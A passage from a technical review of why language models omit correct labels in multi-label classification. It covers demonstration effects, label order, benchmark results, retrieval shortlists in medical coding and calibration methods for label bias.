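| 8B, base | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.90 / 0.22 | 0.88 / 0.07 | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| 70B, base | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.81 / 0.71 |
| 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 0.55 | 0.84 / 0.76 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the activations don't contain enough information to predict later labels. The results for GoEmotions and MFRC fit this conclusion, but on SemEval the score fell by only about 0.1. The GoEmotions and MFRC probes probably had few later labels to learn from, because only 9% of texts in GoEmotions and about 4% in MFRC have two or more correct labels, compared with 86% in SemEval. Common emotions are also easier to guess, which may have helped the SemEval probes.

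Other probes, trained to predict the correct labels, scored higher than the answers of all four models on all three datasets. For the large instruction-tuned model on GoEmotions, the probes scored 0.55 and the model's answers scored 0.40. So the model's activations contained information about the correct labels that it didn't use in its answers. The probes had an advantage, because they learned the annotators' habits from a whole training set, while the model was given only ten examples.

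When a probe fails, the information may still be present in another layer or in a form the probe can't read. Yan and Jia (2025) give a reason to suspect this in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and applied the logit lens to each layer's components. At every step, including the first, the layers' MLPs (the parts that process each token separately) raised the scores of all three answers. Later layers then lowered the scores of answers the model had already given.

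Both models therefore began working on later answers before reaching them in the list. But Yan and Jia analyzed only cases in which all three answers were correct, which were fewer than 15% of the lists for songs and films. Their account explains how a model avoids repeating itself when it succeeds, but not what goes wrong when an answer is missing.

The choice of layer to probe matters more for the number of labels than for their identity. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded before a model began its response. In models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the probes predicted the response's length best in the middle layers and less well near the last layer. Probes for specific content, such as which animal would appear in a story, did best in later layers. A last-layer probe could therefore miss a plan for how many labels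 to write. But predicting length doesn't prove that there is a plan, since some requests call for longer answers and a probe can learn to recognize those requests.

### Learning the number of labels from examples

Demonstrations affect whether a model misses labels most directly through the number of labels each one has. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of demonstrations with several labels. This held on all three datasets of human judgments, for instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.

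Every test text in this experiment had at least two correct labels, so every answer with fewer than two labels missed something. An answer with one label can name at most half of the correct ones. If a share $m$ of the answers have several labels, the average recall $R$ can't exceed

$$R \le m + \frac{1-m}{2} = \frac{1+m}{2}$$

If two of ten demonstrations have multiple labels, and the model gives multiple labels in exactly that share of its answers, recall can't exceed 60%, however well the model recognizes each emotion. Even with five of ten, recall can't exceed 75%.

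*Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case. Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, was given questions that have several correct answers. When each of the five demonstrations showed only one of its correct answers, the model gave only one answer per question, and recall was low. The answers in the demonstrations were correct but incomplete. The same could happen to anyone who takes examples from a collection in which annotators recorded only the main category of each text.

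Which answer the demonstrations showed also made a difference. Results tended to be better when it was one that the model itself found probable. Examples can therefore influence both the number of answers and their quality, and an experiment on omissions has to keep these apart. Pairs of hotel reviews with the following labels would do so:

| Labels of the two demonstrations | Preference they could teach | Number they could teach |
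|---|---|---|
| noise; noise | noise | one |
| noise; staff | none | one |
| noise + billing; noise + staff | noise | two |
| noise + billing; staff + booking | none | two |

Suppose the model answers only "noise" for the review with three correct labels. If it does this after the first pair but names several labels after the second, the repeated label is the likely cause, and the omission counts as anchoring. If it gives one label after each of the first two pairs but several after the others, it has a count bias.

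The two influences are hard to separate completely because demonstrations with more labels also show the individual labels more often. Some of the effect that Ma and colleagues found could therefore come from label frequency.

### The order of labels inside the examples

Changing the order of answers within each demonstration can also change how many answers the model gives. Lee and colleagues kept the same questions and answers but sorted the answers to each question alphabetically. On average, 93.7% of neighbouring pairs in Llama 2's own answers were then in alphabetical order, compared with 51% to 59% after randomly ordered demonstrations. The model also gave about 1.5 more answers per question, possibly because a regular pattern is easier to continue.

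The extra answers weren't necessarily correct. On QUEST, a set of questions that often have ten or more answers, alphabetical order lowered precision from 23.9% to 20.5% and left recall about the same. Putting the answers that the model found easiest first did better:

| Order of answers in the demonstrations | Recall, QUEST development set | Recall, QUEST test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9% | 19.7% |
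| Easiest for the model first | 19.6% | 20.8% |
| Easiest for the model last | 17.0% | 18.4% |

These differences are small. They were even smaller, and mostly not significant, when Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 demonstrations with an order based on Llama 2's preferences.

An unusual order can also make newer models leave items out. Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, asked models for complete sets of facts on 37 topics, such as the states of Germany. They wrote the beginning of each answer and let the model continue. Models did best when the answer began with the first item in the customary order, and left out markedly more items when it began with several shuffled ones. For example, Gemma-3 12B usually lists all 16 German states alphabetically, but it tends to omit Bremen when the answer begins with nine states in random order.

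Schrader and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves all the items, then sorts them in later layers and picks the next one. The model might then easily skip an item whose usual place has already passed, like anger in the tweet example. The researchers confirmed the main result on models from the Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS families. GPT-OSS 20B is a reasoning model, but the test supplied the start of its answer, so the result shows little about lists that a model writes after thinking through each item. Labels in a prompt also differ from remembered facts because the model can look back at the candidate list.

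The order of the decisions can affect accuracy even when a model must decide on every label and so cannot end the list early. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) compares orders for four decisions about toxic comments. Reversing the standard order lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 71.0% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 84.2% to 82.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by one percentage point in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

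When the candidate list is ranked, writing each demonstration's labels in the same order gives the model a regular pattern but leaves the low-ranked labels until last. A model that goes down the hotel list and sometimes stops early would then miss cleanliness most often and never miss noise. This would look like primacy bias, although the model doesn't prefer any of the three labels. Reversing the label order in the demonstrations, but not in the candidate list, would help to distinguish early stopping from primacy bias. If the model follows the reversed order and now misses noise most often, the cause is early stopping. If it still misses mainly cleanliness, the more likely reason is the label's rank in the candidate list or the evidence in the review.

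## How many correct labels are missed, and the part examples play

In a 2025 benchmark of questions with several correct options, large language models missed between 14% and 40% of the correct answers. The prompts contained no examples, so examples can't have caused these omissions. When researchers added examples, omissions seem to have risen in some experiments and fallen in others. None of these experiments varied the examples, the candidate order and the number of labels independently.

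### Omissions without examples

*SATA-BENCH* has 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each and about 3.6 on average. A typical question asks which of six topics a news report covers, or which of 15 subjects a European law covers. The researchers shuffled the options and told the models that every question had more than one correct answer. The table shows results for four of the 27 models and for crowd workers without expert knowledge. The count error is the number of options chosen minus the number of correct options, averaged over all questions.

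| | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Count error | Right number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 45.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.6% | 87.0% | 77.2% | −0.52 | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22.1% |
| Crowd workers | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34.1% |

The highest exact match was o3's 41.8%, even though 24 of the 27 models had a precision between 80% and 90%. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the two highest precision scores, but it chose few options and missed about four in ten of the correct ones.

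Seven smaller models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, had a recall of only 31% to 53%, but the researchers tested them differently. The researchers counted an option as chosen if its letter had a first-token probability above a threshold. Since these probabilities add up to one, a third or fourth correct option can easily fall below the threshold even if the model can identify it as correct.

Models missed more correct options on questions that had more of them, and exact match fell too. Part of this is arithmetic. If a model finds each correct option 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds both of two options in 64% of questions but all of five in only 33%. On average, it misses 0.4 options per question when two are correct and 1.0 when five are. The increase in missed options therefore doesn't prove that models get worse at recognizing labels when more of them are correct.

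The researchers suspect that models choose too few options because most of their training and testing involves questions with one correct answer. They didn't test this explanation.

### Count errors and avoided options

The count error can hide omissions, because a wrong choice cancels a missed label:

$$\text{count error} = \text{wrong labels chosen} - \text{correct labels missed}$$

GPT-4.1's average count error was almost zero, yet it missed about 14% of the correct options and chose roughly as many wrong ones. It chose the right number of options on fewer than half of the questions. An average near zero therefore shows only that a model doesn't choose too few or too many options overall.

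*SATA-BENCH* also measures whether models avoid particular letters. For each letter $i$, let $r_i$ be the number of times the model chooses it divided by the number of times it is correct. The selection probability divergence is

$$\text{SPD} = \sum_{i} (r_i - 1) \ln r_i$$

A letter adds nothing to this sum if the model chooses it exactly as often as it is correct. It adds 0.35 if the model chooses it half as often, and 2.07 if the model chooses it a tenth as often.

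A model can have a high SPD because it chooses too few options overall, even if it doesn't avoid particular letters. Llama 3.1 70B chose about 2.5 options per question where 3.6 were correct. If that shortfall had been spread evenly across all 15 letters, its SPD would have been about 1.7. The measured value was 1.81, so choosing too few options could account for nearly all of it.

Comparing recall between letters is a more direct test. Even Gemini 2.5, the least biased model on these measures, had a recall for the letter M 6.3% below its average. The researchers had shuffled the options, so no letter had a fixed meaning. But M always comes late in the list, so the lower recall could reflect a bias against either the letter or its position.

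### Single answers from newer models

The models in that benchmark date from spring 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also give only one label when several are correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 927 cybersecurity questions with more than one correct option. Eight models gave just one letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of them (median 26.2%), missing at least one correct option each time.

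The wording may partly explain the missed answers. The general instruction used the plural "answers", but individual questions could be read as having only one. In one case, though, the question used the plural "controls", and Gemma 4 still named only one of the two correct options.

In *AbductionBench* (2026), all the models were less accurate when they could choose any number of hypotheses than when they had to choose exactly one. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, by between 4 and 7 for four other models, and by 28 for a Qwen model with 2 billion weights. This is evidence that choosing a set is harder, but not that models choose too few hypotheses, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between leaving out correct hypotheses and adding wrong ones.

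### Adding five examples

*SATA-BENCH* also tests several prompt changes on three models and reports the averages. In the table, unevenness is the standard deviation of recall across letters, in percentage points. The last column is an estimate, because the published results for these prompts don't include recall.

| Prompt | Exact match | Precision | Unevenness | Count error | Labels missed per question |
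|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.00% | 84.62% | 7.37 | −0.25 | 0.77 |
| Five examples | 28.35% | 76.61% | 17.33 | −0.42 | 1.17 |
| One option at a time | 30.50% | 86.28% | 4.81 | −0.64 | 1.05 |
| One option at a time, five examples | 30.87% | 85.80% | 7.93 | −0.48 | 0.93 |
| Average number of answers given | 27.33% | 76.17% | 14.90 | −0.40 | 1.17 |
| True number of answers given | 53.95% | 83.30% | 3.45 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

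The estimate uses the average number of correct options, $c = 3.62$, the count error $d$ and the precision $P$. A model chooses $c + d$ options per question, and about a share $P$ of them are correct, so

$$\text{missed} \approx c - P\,(c + d)$$

For the 20 large models with published recall, this method comes within about 3 percentage points of the true figure, or 0.11 labels per question.

With five examples, the models missed an estimated 0.4 more correct labels per question, an increase of about half, which is well outside the method's error. The count error changed by less, from −0.25 to −0.42, because the models also chose more wrong options, about 0.75 per question instead of 0.52, and these offset some of the additional missed labels.

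The wording of the prompt changed along with the examples, so this is weaker evidence that examples cause omissions than it looks. The standard prompt begins with a statement that more than one answer is correct. The published prompt with five examples begins with a request for "the best answer" out of four candidates, and the request for all that apply comes only later. A model that followed that first request would give fewer answers with or without examples.

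The models did about as badly when the researchers replaced the five examples with a sentence giving the average number of correct answers, 3.63. These results are averages across three models, so one model may account for most of the decline.

The prompts that told models to consider the options one at a time allow a fairer comparison, because the versions with and without examples open with the same request for the best answer. With examples that included written reasoning about each option, the count error moved from −0.64 to −0.48, and the estimated number of missed labels fell from 1.05 to 0.93. That drop is about as large as the possible error, so the safest conclusion is that the examples didn't increase omissions.

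In both comparisons, recall became more uneven across letters when the prompt contained examples. This may be because some letters were correct more often than others in the five examples, as in the tests where the correct answer never moved. The researchers don't report which letters were correct in the examples, and testing this explanation would require an experiment with several sets of examples.

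### Telling the model how many labels to choose

Exact match rose from 33.00% to 53.95% when the prompt gave the number of correct answers for each question. *SATA-BENCH* concludes that models can often identify individual correct answers but can't determine how many there are.

However, knowing the number of correct labels makes guessing easier. The hotel review has six candidate labels, which can form 57 sets of two or more, but only 20 of those sets have exactly three labels. A blind guess would be right 1.8% of the time without the number and 5% of the time with it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from ruling out wrong sets, even for a model with no bias toward short answers.

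The estimated number of missed labels also fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.67 per question. Exact match can improve much more than recall if the remaining errors fall on fewer questions. For example, if two answers each miss one label, neither is an exact match, but if one misses two labels and the other misses none, one is. Not knowing the number of correct labels seems to explain many of the failures in exact match, but less clearly most of the missing labels. Even when the models knew the number, 46% of their answers were wrong, so they often chose the wrong labels too.

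In another test, the researchers split a question with three correct and six wrong options into three questions, each with one correct option and the same six wrong ones. The models got all the parts right for 45.53% of the original questions, 12.5 points more than with the standard prompt. The improvement could come from the models not having to decide when to stop, or from the correct labels no longer competing with one another.

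### Labels lost before the model chooses

With a large catalogue, a system can miss a correct label before the language model has a chance to choose it. Suppose a set of texts has 100 correct labels in total. The retriever puts 90 of them on the shortlists, and the language model chooses 60 of those. The system then has 10 shortlist misses and 30 selection misses, and its recall is a product:

$$\underbrace{\frac{60}{100}}_{\text{overall recall}} = \underbrace{\frac{90}{100}}_{\text{shortlist recall}} \times \underbrace{\frac{60}{90}}_{\text{selection recall}}$$

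The language model's own recall is 0.67, not 0.60. Only selection misses can result from the examples in the prompt where the model chooses.

A model that chooses labels from a shortlist misses every correct label the shortlist leaves out. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, the shortlists for legal documents held 31.2% of the correct labels, so even a model that chose perfectly from them would reach an F1 of about 47.6%, since $2 \times 0.312 / (1 + 0.312) \approx 0.476$.

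Medical coding shows where real systems lose labels. Coders assign each hospital note a set of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose American version has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, describe a system in which GPT-4o first turns a note into short descriptions of the patient's conditions. A retriever finds codes for each description, a second program reranks and shortens the list, and GPT-4o makes the final choice. They measured recall after each step on 61 notes:

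| Step | Codes left per note | Recall | Precision | Correct codes lost, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 467 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 27 |
| Reranking | 49 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 11 |
| Choice by GPT-4o | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 9 |

The system missed 47 of every 100 correct codes, but GPT-4o rejected only about 9 of them in the final step, a selection recall of about 0.85. The other 38 never reached the list it chose from, mostly because the retriever hadn't found them. GPT-4o also contributed to these misses, because it wrote the descriptions the retriever used. When Chen and colleagues replaced those descriptions with medical terms taken directly from the note, overall recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19.

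The system also chose 9.7 codes per note, slightly more than the 8.9 it should have chosen, but still missed nearly half of the correct ones. Encouraging such a system to write longer lists would recover few of the missing codes, because they usually aren't among the options it can choose from.

More recent models have similar trouble when they do the searching themselves. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and four other models tools for looking up codes. They then traced the codes that the models missed for injuries and external causes, which often require several related codes:

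| Missed codes | Never found in a search | Found but lost during checking |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 66% | 9% |
| How it happened | 86% | 0% |
| Where it happened | 83% | 6% |
| Other circumstances | 79% | 14% |

Losses at the final steps were at most 3%. The categories in the published breakdown don't add up to 100%, so the causes of some misses remain unclear, but failed searches were clearly the main cause. Coding rules require a code for the place of an accident even if nothing in the note prompts the model to look for one.

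Neither study tested the effect of examples. The prompts printed in *KREL* contain none, and Yock and colleagues varied the tools and instructions instead. Their results are still a reason not to assume that examples are to blame for low overall recall.

### Examples in systems with a shortlist

Examples can also affect how a system builds its shortlist. In *ICXML*, Zhu and Zamani (2023) had GPT-3.5 label texts from two catalogues, with about 131,000 and 312,000 labels. They had no labelled examples, so their system made its own. In one version, a retriever picks the 30 labels closest to the new text, and GPT-3.5 writes an example text for each. With these examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 then suggests ten labels in its own words, and the retriever matches each to ten real labels. GPT-3.5 chooses from the combined shortlist with no examples in the prompt.

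On the larger catalogue, which suggests related Wikipedia articles, this system led at first place but not further down:

| System | Precision at 1 | Recall at 1 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 23.7% | 13.1% | 29.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented examples, then choice | 27.8% | 14.9% | 29.0% | 35.6% |

One would expect this pattern if the model concentrated on the best label and neglected the others. But the differences further down are less than one percentage point, and the two systems differ in much more than their use of examples. Zhu and Zamani report that the shortfall disappeared on a small sample when GPT-4 made the final choice. That suggests a weakness in how GPT-3.5 chose from the list, a step whose prompt contained no examples.

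*In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) has the closest direct test. In their system, Llama 2 generates terms, a retriever finds matching labels, and GPT-4 ranks the best ones. They ran it with and without examples in GPT-4's prompt. The task in three of the four datasets is to match sentences from job advertisements to about 13,900 skills, and in the fourth it is to match medical articles to about 24,300 drug reactions.

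They measured rank precision, which counts the correct labels among the first $K$ and divides by the largest number possible:

$$\text{RP@}K = \frac{\text{correct labels in the first } K}{\min(K, \text{number of correct labels})}$$

If a text has no more than $K$ correct labels, this equals recall. That holds for nearly all the job advertisements, because 95% of the texts have at most four correct skills.

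| Dataset | RP@5 without examples | RP@5 with examples | RP@10 without examples | RP@10 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOUSE (jobs) | 52.19 | 56.50 | 66.51 | 65.76 |
| TECH (jobs) | 56.77 | 59.61 | 70.58 | 70.23 |
| TECHWOLF (jobs) | 51.34 | 57.04 | 62.32 | 65.17 |
| BioDEX (drug reactions) | 24.59 | 24.73 | 28.55 | 27.67 |

Examples improved results on the job advertisements by 3 to 6 points when only the first five labels in the list were counted. When the first ten were counted, results fell slightly on three of the four datasets. Each drop is equivalent to losing all the correct labels for only one or two texts in a test set of 250 to 338. The examples mostly moved correct labels higher up the list, and there is no clear sign that they pushed others out of it.

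GPT-4 had to produce a ranked list of ten labels, so the experiment can show whether examples displace correct labels, but not whether they make a model end its list too soon. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also had a program try many sets of examples and keep the set that worked best on about 50 labelled texts. Examples picked by hand might do more harm.

Examples helped far more in the earlier step, where Llama 2 suggests search terms. In a version without GPT-4's ranking, they raised RP@10 from 30.69 to 52.62 on the HOUSE dataset and from 15.76 to 24.77 on drug reactions. Examples may therefore reduce omissions in a complete system by improving the shortlist, even if they don't improve the final choice.

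### Rare labels and similar examples

Two studies of ordinary classification reached opposite results. One of them, *Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (2026), tested 0 to 10 examples in a task with one correct activity per case. Accuracy rose from 45.4% to 52.8% with two examples and then stayed about level. But average recall over the activities, which gives rare ones the same weight as common ones, fell from 26.4% to 20.3%. With examples, the model did better on common activities but missed rare ones more often.

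*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that models judging whether a text was biased generally missed fewer biased texts with retrieved examples than with random ones. The improvement was greater when models had to give several labels. A model that simply copied the label of one similar text should have missed more of those labels. Because both prompts contained examples, the comparison can't show whether either kind is better than none.

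### Coding feedback from hospitals

A pilot experiment shows that examples can reduce the number of single-label answers and still bias which labels models choose. In *Modulating Multi-Label Tendency in Zero-Shot LLM Coding*, Choo and Hong (2026) had models sort 1,441 comments from users of a clinical decision support system in South Korean hospitals. The models could assign each comment a main category and a second one from a list of seven. For instance, a complaint about a missing mobile app and an uncooperative IT department belongs under both technology and organization.

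Without examples, the reasoning model Magistral assigned only one category to 96.0% of the comments, and a Qwen3 model did so for 54.1%. People who coded a sample of 150 comments assigned only one category to between 16.7% and 41.3% of them.

In pilot tests, Choo and Hong found that examples labelled "technology" and "organization" made the model use that pair too often. They don't report how often, but they do give figures for three other sets of examples, which they tested on Magistral:

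| | Few examples | Selected examples | Comprehensive examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category only | 78.6% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| Technology as main category | 90.9% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Within technology: interface and features | 28.1% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| Within technology: AI and accuracy | 55.0% | 45.4% | 43.6% |

All three sets of examples lowered the share of single-category answers from the original 96%. But the share of technology comments that Magistral assigned to the interface was nearly twice as high with one set as with another. The comments were the same each time, so at least some of those assignments must have been wrong or arbitrary.

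Even with the comprehensive examples, Magistral missed many labels. If the human sample is representative, at least 58.7% of the comments should have two labels. Magistral gave two to 26.8%, so it would have missed a label in at least 31.9% of the comments. Choo and Hong had no correct answers for the full dataset, so they couldn't check which labels were missing. The experiment is evidence that examples affect which labels the model chooses and how many, but it can't show that the favored label displaced a correct one.

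### An experiment to separate the causes

The hotel review with three correct labels can show what a decisive experiment would look like. The candidate list would have 12 labels: noise, billing, cleanliness and nine wrong ones. All the correct labels are on the list, so shortlist misses are impossible. Each prompt contains six examples, and the experimenter changes three things independently:

| What changes | First setting | Second setting | What stays the same |
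|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the examples | Noise in three of six | Noise in none | Billing and cleanliness never appear |
| Order of the candidates | Noise first | Noise seventh | Places of billing and cleanliness |
| Labels per example | One | Three | Number of examples and how often noise appears |

These settings form eight combinations. Wrong labels fill the remaining places in the examples, spread as evenly as possible so that none stands out. Each example text has to match its labels exactly. Examples with one label therefore need different texts from examples with three, so the experimenter should repeat the test with several sets of texts.

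The baseline is a prompt without examples, run with both candidate orders. Its instructions must match those in the other prompts word for word, which they did not in the main *SATA-BENCH* comparison.

The experimenter would record which correct labels the model misses as well as how many. Four invented answers, all with the same candidate order, show why:

| Noise in the examples | Labels per example | Answer | Missed |
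|---|---|---|---|
| Three of six | One | noise | billing, cleanliness |
| None | One | billing | noise, cleanliness |
| Three of six | Three | noise, billing | cleanliness |
| None | Three | noise, billing, cleanliness | none |

When the examples have one label each, the model misses two labels whether or not noise is repeated, but repeating it changes which ones. When the examples have three labels each, repeating noise makes the model miss one more label. Both effects are anchoring. The short answers in the first two rows come from a count bias, caused by the number of labels per example. Recall alone would not show the effect of repeating noise in those rows.

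Changing the candidate order deliberately is essential, because in real systems the candidates near the top also tend to fit the text better. In the tests by Yock and colleagues, correct codes tended to appear earlier in the search than wrong ones. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that relevant passages also tend to come early in training data for ranking models.

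In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) inserted one correct answer at different places among up to 160 candidates and found that answers late in the list became harder to recover as the list grew. Adding examples to the prompt didn't stop accuracy from falling. An effect that doesn't show up with 12 labels could therefore appear with 100, so the experiment should include both.

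The review is only one text, and a full experiment might use 500 texts with three correct labels each. Each correct label would take the role of noise equally often, so that a preference for particular words cancels out. With five sets of examples for each of the eight combinations, plus two prompts without examples, each text would need 42 prompts, for a total of 21,000 model calls for one list length. Running the same texts through a real retriever afterwards would show how many labels the system loses before the examples can influence the choice.

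## Corrections to scores, prompts and decoding

Most corrections for label bias use calibration, which adjusts the model's label scores before a program picks a label. Calibration can move a neglected label up the ranking, but it doesn't determine how many labels to keep. Methods for recovering missed labels therefore also change the question the model is asked or the way it builds its list of labels.

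### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed contextual calibration alongside their tests of GPT-3. They kept the prompt and its examples but replaced the text to be classified with "N/A". An unbiased model should then give the labels equal probability. After one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

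$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid C, x)\,/\,\hat{P}(y \mid C)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid C, x)\,/\,\hat{P}(y' \mid C)}$$

Here $\hat{P}(y \mid C)$ is the estimated bias. Suppose the model assigns two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real text. Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives about 0.39 and 0.61. The second label now scores higher because the real text raised its probability from 0.3 to 0.4.

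With two labels, this raises the probability cutoff for the first label from 50% to 70%. In the simplified model of label bias, the correction uses the log odds for the empty input as an estimate of $b_C$ and subtracts it.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for three inputs with no content: "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. With no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the accuracy of their smallest GPT-3 model on news topics from 44.7% to 63.2%. The largest gain on any task was 30 points. Because the examples stay in the prompt, the estimate covers the combined effect of label frequency, example order and the preference for certain words. It applies only to that prompt, so changing the examples or their order requires a new estimate.

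### Other ways to estimate the bias

An empty input may not be neutral. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that using "N/A" made GPT-J's corrected answers lean toward "positive" on sentiment tasks. Correcting with this input also misses what they call domain-label bias, a preference caused by the typical vocabulary of a dataset. Medical notes, for example, contain many words associated with "sick", even when the patient is healthy.

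They measured this on tweets that were either hateful or neutral. Given random English words, GPT-J had no preference between the two labels. Given random words from the tweets themselves, it put "hate" at 95%. Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore uses 20 strings of random words from the dataset, each as long as an average text, and divides by the average label probabilities. The table shows macro-F1 on three tweet datasets with a strong bias of this kind:

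| Model and number of examples | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, contextual calibration did much worse than no correction. Fei and colleagues picked these datasets because the domain bias was strong, so their method's advantage is larger here than it would be on most tasks.

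Random words fail too when a task compares two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, looked at a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward "yes". Random words also gave a skewed estimate. Zhou and colleagues instead averaged the model's scores over a batch of $M$ real texts and subtracted that average:

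$$\text{score}(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid C, x) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y \mid C, x_i)$$

Batch calibration needs no extra model calls, and it did best on average over 13 classification tasks with two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and one example per prompt. But it can treat a label's real frequency as bias. Suppose an unbiased model gives positive reviews log odds of +2 and negative ones −2, and 80% of the batch is positive. The average is then +1.2. Subtracting it leaves clear reviews with the same labels, at +0.8 and −3.2, but a mildly positive review at +0.5 drops to −0.7 and becomes negative. Batch calibration therefore tends to favor rare labels over common ones, which the user may not want.

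Guo and Yuan point out that, with two labels, all these methods move a single cutoff on the model's log odds and differ only in where they put it.

### Retrieved examples, long labels and newer methods

The cost of an estimate depends on how often the prompt changes. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that repeated estimates are impractical when a retriever picks new examples for every text, but that ignoring the differences between prompts can hurt performance. For 1,000 texts, the extra model calls would be:

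| Method | Same examples for all texts | New examples for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration, three empty inputs | 3 | 3,000 |
| Domain-context calibration, 20 random texts | 20 | 20,000 |
| Batch calibration | 0 | 0 |

Batch calibration still needs no extra model calls when each of 1,000 inputs has its own prompt, but it averages scores across all those prompts. If one prompt contains mostly "noise" examples and the next mostly "billing", the average hides both biases. This is a weakness for systems that retrieve examples similar to each input, because those examples tend to share a label.

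Labels of several tokens cause another problem, because a correction based only on the first token ignores the rest, and each added token already lowers a label's probability. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version of contextual calibration that considers the whole label. In the hotel catalogue, this would matter most for "food and drink".

*RBCorr* compares its own correction with two older ones, contextual calibration and batch calibration, on Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. Its correction reduced bias the most in nearly all cases. It also generally improved accuracy the most on questions with two or three choices, while batch calibration did best on questions with four. Both generally improved accuracy more than contextual calibration did.

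Label bias can persist after calibration. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and found substantial bias both before and after correction.

### When shifting the scores isn't enough

Liu applied contextual calibration to Pythia-1B with prompts in which all the examples had the same, wrong label. The correction raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on arithmetic and from 0% to 60% on telling dogs from cats, but left it at 0% on negation.

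Liu reports that calibration leaves a gap of 40 points on animals, but this gap is measured from a perfect score. With balanced labels, the same model recognized only 56% of the dogs in Liu's main test, so calibration brought it to about the level it reaches with balanced labels. The negation task is better evidence of damage that calibration can't repair, provided the model can do that task with balanced labels.

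Such a correction can fail in two ways. In the simplified model, eight "cat" labels moved the log odds from +2 to −3 for a dog and from −2 to −7 for a cat. If the empty input gives −5, subtracting it restores +2 and −2, and both answers are right. If it gives only −2, the results are −1 and −5, and the model still labels both animals "cat". A better estimate of the shift would fix this. The correction also fails if the examples have pushed the two descriptions to the same log odds, because no cutoff can then separate them.

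Division can also worsen the bias when the estimated probability is close to zero. Liu reports this for a related method and the nonsense label "foo", which is very improbable after an empty input. Dividing by that small probability strengthened the preference for "foo".

These corrections also work better on scores than on text that the model writes. Guo and Yuan tried one inside the decoding loop of diffusion models, which fill in an answer over several steps. They counted a case as repaired if the model then gave the positive label to between 20% and 80% of the texts. The correction repaired 4 of 96 cases.

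### Correcting for position

If a prompt includes a list of candidate labels and the list stays the same, the label scores for an empty input such as "N/A" reflect the model's preferences for each label's word, position in the list and letter. Contextual calibration can therefore subtract all three. Rotating the candidates and averaging the scores cancels only the position and letter preferences.

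But contextual calibration may overcorrect. Wang and colleagues shuffled their label lists and argued from the results that order matters more when a text gives the model little information, and an empty input gives it none. The preference for the first label in the list could therefore be much stronger with "N/A" than with a clear complaint about noise. One check is to correct the answers for two list orders separately and see whether they agree. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) does this for rating scales in their natural and reversed order, with one empty query for each.

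A method called AnyJev combines the two corrections by dividing out a preference for certain labels and averaging the log probabilities over all rotations of the list. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that this lowered the rate of changed answers from 0.33 to 0.14 and 0.18 on two tasks with 20 options, but required 20 passes through the model for each text.

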